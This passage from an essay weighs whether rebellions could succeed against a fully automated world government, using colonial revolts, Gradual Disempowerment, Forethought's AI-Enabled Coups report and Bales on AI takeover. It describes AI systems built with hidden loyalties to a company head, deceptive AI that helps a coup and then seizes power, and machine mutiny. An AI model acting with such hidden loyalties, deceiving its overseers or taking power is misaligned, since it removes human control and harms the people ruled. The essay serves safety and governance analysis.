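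Rebels would have their best chance when the government's leaders were divided, perhaps after a ruler's death or a disputed election. The slaves of Saint-Domingue rose after three years of political conflict among the free population. Mack's account of quarrels over the cost of a war would also apply to a world government, since regions far from a revolt would object to paying to suppress it. His exception for settlers would apply too. A government might treat a revolt in one distant province as a limited war, but if the rebels aimed at the capital, its leaders would have no other country to go home to and would probably fight to the end.

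### Replacing taxpayers, soldiers and police

All these weaknesses exist because governments need people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could gradually end this need. According to the paper, states serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, but also because states depend on them for taxes, labour and military service, which may matter even more. The paper draws on Charles Tilly, who argued that such dependence made states more responsive. Governments that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. This argument applies Robinson's point about colonies to every state.

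Kulveit and colleagues use "rentier states", which live largely on oil or other outside income, to show what happens when a government depends less on its people. Citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its income to keep elites and the army loyal. The comparison supports their case only up to a point, because a ruler who must buy the army's loyalty still needs an army, while a sufficiently automated government might not.

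They describe several changes that AI could bring:

- If AI systems did most of the work, the government could tax the profits they made instead of people's wages.
- Human soldiers and police can overthrow a government, stand aside while others overthrow it, or refuse an order. Automated forces could greatly reduce all of these risks.
- Better surveillance might let the government predict unrest and stop it before it became serious.
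- AI systems might draft and interpret laws so complicated that ordinary people could no longer use them to challenge the state.

Nobody would have to plan this. Officials might adopt each system because it was cheaper or less corrupt than the people it replaced. Crime might fall, public services might improve, and citizens could become richer. They could discover only later that strikes and protests no longer had any effect.

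*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, examines a faster route. It notes that even dictators rely on other people, and describes how a small group might use AI to stop doing so. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him. The head of an AI company could build systems with a hidden loyalty to himself and sell them to the army. A few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves and use them to design weapons or take over military machines by hacking.

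A coup leader would not need to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody else could intervene. After taking power, he could replace strikers with machines, and later his own allies. Forethought thinks that if this happened in the country with the most advanced AI, he might effectively gain control of the rest of the world.

The report, published in April 2025, says that all this would require AI far more capable than any that existed then, including robots that could fully replace soldiers and manual workers. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost $18 an hour to operate and that mass production might bring this below $1. The cost would then fall at least eighteenfold, compared with fivefold, from 1 to 0.2, in the invented example. But the estimate covers only operating costs and does not show that such a robot could control a hostile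 town.

If the machines did work, they would lower more than c. They would have no relatives among the rebels and would not catch fevers. If they never mutinied, F would stay at 40 and the holding cost would be only 8. Refusing to work would also achieve less. If strikes and boycotts cut V from 100 to 30, a ruler with a human garrison costing 40 should leave, but one with a machine garrison costing 8 should stay. If machines also did the strikers' jobs, a strike might not lower V at all. The resignations and tax strikes in Gandhi's programme would have little effect on a government that needed neither clerks nor taxpayers.

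A world government without rivals would have less reason to automate. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to adopt AI partly to keep up with other states, and Forethought expects military competition to rush armies into using it. A world government would face neither pressure and could keep human soldiers. It might still prefer machines because they were cheaper and more obedient, and it would already have them if it had used them to defeat its last rival.

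### What would restrain such a ruler?

A ruler's need for its subjects' labour did not reliably protect them. French ministers preferred to spare the workers of Saint-Domingue, but they left Rochambeau in command while he continued to drown them. A ruler that did not need the labour would lack even that reason for restraint.

Ireland better shows what else can restrain a government. In 1921 Britain did not need the rebels' labour, but voters, American opinion and reluctant soldiers gave ministers reason to hesitate before imposing martial law.

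A world government would have no foreign opinion to consider. Voters could restrain it only if their votes still decided who governed. Kulveit and colleagues fear that elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems to tell them what laws to pass and even what the law was. A fully automated army would also have no reluctant soldiers like the French naval captains who secretly released prisoners they were supposed to kill, or the two platoons of the Garhwal Rifles that refused to act against crowds in Peshawar. Its machines would refuse such orders only if someone had designed them to.

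Forethought recommends that AI systems obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and that governments make sure no single person can direct enough military AI to carry one out. It admits that the rules would be hard to write. Laws, orders and moral principles often conflict, and an army may not trust a machine to reject an order that its commander says is legal. The timing matters even more, because a ruler who already controlled the machines and their designers could remove the rules. The rules would therefore have to be in place before anyone had that control.

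The ruler's values would also matter, and subjects would have little influence over them. Some rulers might be generous, especially if machines had made everything cheap. Others might ignore people who were no longer useful. Slavery in Saint-Domingue was brutal because planters wanted as much sugar as possible from each worker, and a ruler with machines would have no reason to drive people that way.

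But being ignored is not necessarily safe. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems might compete with people for land, energy and raw materials. If machines could use these more productively, people might become unable to afford necessities even if no one wished to harm them. In the inequality, V would then come from the land and its resources, and the territory might be worth more to the ruler with the people gone. Colonial peoples were usually in the opposite position, because their work was a large part of what made the colony valuable.

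### Machines that disagree or fail

The machines might not obey their owner as expected. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales considers what would happen if AI systems took power for themselves. He distinguishes three things people could lose. Under "domination", AI systems would have illegitimate power over people. "Incapacitation" would deprive people of the ability to build good lives, and "disenfranchisement" would deprive humanity of a say in how civilisation developed. He concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is still speculative.

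Bales also notes that AI systems might not all want the same thing. Some might care about people and create safeguards for them. Whether different systems would cooperate depends partly on whether humans had anything to offer them as allies. Toussaint Louverture benefited from the rivalry between France and Spain, but only because both empires needed the soldiers he commanded. People with nothing to offer would have to hope that at least one side cared about them for their own sake.

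In 1857 Britain lost most of the Bengal Army but kept those of Madras and Bombay. A machine mutiny would probably not be so contained. Forethought warns that a whole AI workforce could be derived from a few compromised systems, in which case a hidden loyalty or defect could affect every machine at once. It recommends buying military AI from several independent suppliers, which resembles the British policy after 1858 of mixing soldiers from different communities so that they would not unite. Both measures would protect a government against losing its whole army at once. Using independent suppliers could also make it harder for one person to control the whole army, as Forethought intends, so a dictator would try to avoid it.

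The dictator's subjects might gain nothing from such a mutiny, because the AI that replaced him would need them no more than he did. One commenter on the LessWrong forum, in a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, argues that a person who seizes power with AI has to trust it and cannot easily use other people to control it, which would make it easier for AI systems with different goals to take power from him. Forethought also thinks that a coup carried out with deceptive AI might succeed only until the AI seized power itself.

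### Bargaining power that might remain

Automation might also replace only some of the people involved. Suppose 80 enforcement machines could not run without ten human technicians. The government would no longer fear a mutiny by thousands of soldiers, but those ten could stop the whole force by walking out, so each would have far more power than a soldier in a colonial army. But the government could pay ten people very well and watch them closely, which would make them harder for rebels to win over.

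Property is another possible source of influence. Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay wealthy by owning shares in automated businesses or receiving an income from the government, even as their share of economic power shrank. They could spend this wealth on organising, but it would be a weak defence against the government, which could confiscate the shares or stop the payments.

80,000 Hours notes that new technology might also help resistance movements share information, and that strong encryption could protect their messages from surveillance. Machines need electricity, factories and spare parts, which rebels could attack as crowds attacked the Indian railways in 1942. In the invented example, a ruler that needed 80 machines should leave only if sabotage raised the cost of each one from 0.2 to more than 1.25, over six times as much. Whether rebels could do this would depend on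 how well the government protected its power stations and factories, and on whether people still worked in them.

These remaining sources of power would probably be greatest while automation was incomplete. A general strike can hurt a government that still needs most of its workers, but may be useless ten years later. People who wanted permanent rights would therefore do better to bargain before the government replaced them, although many might not yet see the need.

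Haiti, Ireland and India do not show how a revolt against a singleton would end, because their rulers were human, governed through other people, and could withdraw to a country of their own. Kulveit and colleagues write that it is hard to see how much societies depend on human participation "because we have never seen its absence". That is a reason to be cautious about predicting either success or failure. We have no example of a fully automated government crushing a revolt, but Gandhi's campaigns do not show that non-cooperation would work against one either. Even rentier states, the nearest comparison that Kulveit and colleagues offer, have human soldiers who can change sides.
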